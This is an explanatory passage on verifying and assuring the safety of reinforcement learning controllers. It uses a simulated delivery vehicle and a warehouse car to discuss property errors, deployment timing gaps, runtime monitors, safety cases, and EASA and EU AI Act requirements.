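*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents an example in which the result depended on the starting states. A simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. A verification team tested the trained network from random starting positions. They also ran 5,000 trials to estimate a simplified Markov chain, which they analysed with a model checker. Finally, they tested starting positions 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle.

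| Result | 500 random starts | Model checker | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The model checker's results agree well with the random tests, which supports using the simplified chain. But both sets of results are for missions that start at random positions. When the vehicle starts near the obstacle, it misses the first two targets, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans.

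The favourable results are also weaker than they look. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the figures are averages, and many missions could exceed 20 even with an average of 15.5. For the first requirement, a result of 60.8% over 500 missions shows only that the true rate is at least about 57%, with 95% confidence. The model checker's 60.4% is exact for the chain, but the chain is also an estimate, and the margin above 60% is too small to rule out sampling error.

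A property can also contain a mistake. The model-checking formulas printed in the paper require a collision in at least 60% of missions and arrival at the goal in at most 10%, because the two bounds are swapped. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint. But a model checker given the same incorrect formulas would check them without reporting an error.

A mistake in the assumptions can make a proof succeed even if the policy is unsafe. Suppose an engineer means to assume that the car starts more than 3 m and less than 5 m from the obstacle, but swaps the numbers and writes "more than 5 m and less than 3 m". No starting state satisfies this, so no run can violate the property, and the solver reports that the property holds. A simple safeguard is to ask the solver for one run that satisfies all the assumptions. Another is to break the policy on purpose, for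 example by making the car never stop, and check that the proof fails.

Missing requirements are harder to catch because every formula that was written may be correct. Imrie and colleagues mention a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It could meet all three requirements and still damage its load, depending on how it carries it.

### Software that differs from the policy

Before a policy runs on a machine, engineers usually convert it to another format, and they may reduce the precision of its arithmetic. Timing can matter as much as numerical precision. Suppose the car moves exactly 2 m per step, as in the original proof, but its software is slow and bases each decision on the previous gap reading. The car is 4 m from the obstacle and goes, which leaves 2 m. It should now stop, but the software still uses the 4 m reading, so the car goes again and hits the obstacle. With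 this delay, the threshold has to be 4 m, because the car may take two steps before it reacts.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this gap in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It asks developers to list the properties that a trained model must keep and to verify that conversion and optimisation preserve them. EASA expects this to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Developers also have to assess differences between the computer used for training and the one used for verification, including their mathematical libraries.

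### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A system can monitor some assumptions while it runs. The car could measure each step by comparing successive gaps and switch to a slower gear once a step exceeds 2.7 m, before steps reach the 3 m that the proof allows. This works if wear or a wet floor lengthens the steps gradually. But if the car starts with a gap of 3.2 m and covers 3.5 m in its first step, it crashes before it has measured anything. The monitor therefore also depends on an assumption about how quickly step length can change.

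EASA's concept paper calls for monitors of this kind. The system should be able to check that its inputs stay within the range and distribution it was designed for, and that its outputs stay within their performance limits. It should also record the results.

For the racing car, checking that each reading is within the normal range isn't enough, because a reflected ray looks the same as a ray that meets no wall within the sensor's 5 m limit. A monitor that compares many rays might detect a problem, but a missing stretch of wall can also look like the opening of a turn.

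A system also needs something safe to do when an assumption fails. The car can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* raises a similar problem in a case study of a hypothetical trial, in which an agent recommends instructions for aircraft and a human controller decides whether to pass them on. If the radar feed has a gap or a flight plan is out of date, the recommendations may become unreliable without any obvious sign, and the controller can take over only after noticing the problem.

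### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case brings these pieces together. It starts with a claim about the real system, breaks it down into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For the car, the main claim might be that it never hits an obstacle in a certain warehouse:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, the gap stays above 0 for all steps up to 3 m | Proof | Run another solver on the same policy and model |
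| Real steps are at most 3 m long | Motor limit, measurements, runtime monitor | Measure steps on the steepest and wettest floors |
| The reported gap is correct | Sensor tests | Test with dark, shiny and narrow obstacles |
| The software decides as the policy in the proof does, without delay | Comparison of the two on many inputs, timing tests | Repeat the comparison on the car's own computer |
| The property covers every way in which the car can hit an obstacle | Hazard analysis, people reading the policy | Look for a hazard that is missing from the list |

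Putting the claims side by side can reveal that their assumptions are incompatible. The third row requires a perfect sensor, which nobody can supply. An earlier section found that a 3 m threshold tolerates sensor errors of up to 1 m, but that result can't be used to relax this requirement because it assumed 2 m steps. The threshold's spare metre can cover either a 1 m sensor error or a 3 m step, but not both. If the real gap is 2.5 m and the sensor reports 3.5 m, the car goes, and a 3 m step takes it into the obstacle. The threshold has to be at least the longest step plus the largest sensor error, which here is 4 m.

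*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build such a case for a machine learning component in six stages, alongside its development. The stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage, for example if verification shows that the component does not meet a requirement.

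Imrie and colleagues adapt this guidance to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, using the delivery vehicle as their running example. The data stage changes most, because an agent generates its own data by acting. Instead of fixed datasets, this stage produces plans for training, internal tests and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they build the system. Even so, only the tests near the obstacle revealed a problem in the example.

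### What the guidance asks of proofs and explanations

AMLAS-RL encourages formal methods but doesn't require a proof. Imrie and colleagues expect most systems to need a simplified model first, which someone then has to assess to see whether it still captures what matters. They think the attempt is worthwhile even if it fails, because writing a formal model makes people examine the problem closely. The paper doesn't call for explanations of the policy at any stage. It mentions explainable reinforcement learning only in its introduction, as an active area of research.

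EASA's Issue 02 asks for formal methods and explanations for different purposes. It considers formal methods promising for showing that a model is robust in adverse conditions, but says current research limits them to local evaluations, which are roughly checks around particular inputs. Explanations have to serve named groups, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. They should help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and show the absence of unintended behaviour. Issue 02 lists saliency maps among the possible explanation methods but calls the list illustrative.

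As an earlier section explained, a few saliency maps can't achieve the last of these purposes. But EASA also treats evidence of performance as a prerequisite and calls explainability "impractical" without it.

This guidance is only beginning to cover reinforcement learning. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). Its announcement lists reinforcement learning among the techniques the new issue adds. A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later.

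### What the EU AI Act requires

In the original 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. None of the three articles requires a formal proof or prescribes a method of explanation.

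These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that fall under EU product safety law. Aviation is covered separately by Article 108, which amends the EU's aviation safety law, and EASA's 2025 proposal is part of that work.

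### What people can notice and a proof can't

A verifier cannot detect that a property is missing from its input, but people can if they see enough of what the system does and know how it should behave. Readers of Ashok and colleagues' cruise control tree found a modelling fault this way.

Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an image-recognition network for detecting aircraft that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed a helicopter model whose rotor sits on a triangular pylon that resembles a cone. A robustness proof around each training image wouldn't have revealed this, because it only covers images that differ slightly from the originals. Once people understand the mistake, they can collect better images and add cones to the tests.

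Explanations are less useful when the agent has correctly learned a flawed reward. According to the air traffic case study, if a reward gives too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent will be consistently wrong in ways that are hard to detect through explanations alone. A chart of reward components may show that the agent weighs safety against delays as intended, even though the intended weights are wrong. Finding such a fault requires someone who knows which situations matter, and preferably tests of those situations.

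According to the case study, different users need different explanations. A controller has seconds to judge a recommendation and needs a reason in air traffic control terms, while a developer needs to know what the network estimated and where it was uncertain. Reading an explanation takes the controller's attention away from the traffic, so a longer one can make supervision worse.

A verifier can help people find a weakness in the property by producing runs that satisfy it. For the car with a threshold of 3 m and steps of up to 3 m, an engineer could ask for the permitted run that ends closest to the obstacle. The solver might return a run in which the car starts 3.01 m away, moves 3 m and stops 1 cm from the obstacle. This run satisfies "the gap stays above 0", but the property is too weak if the obstacle could be a person. If the engineer requires a gap of half a metre instead, the threshold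 has to rise to 3.5 m.
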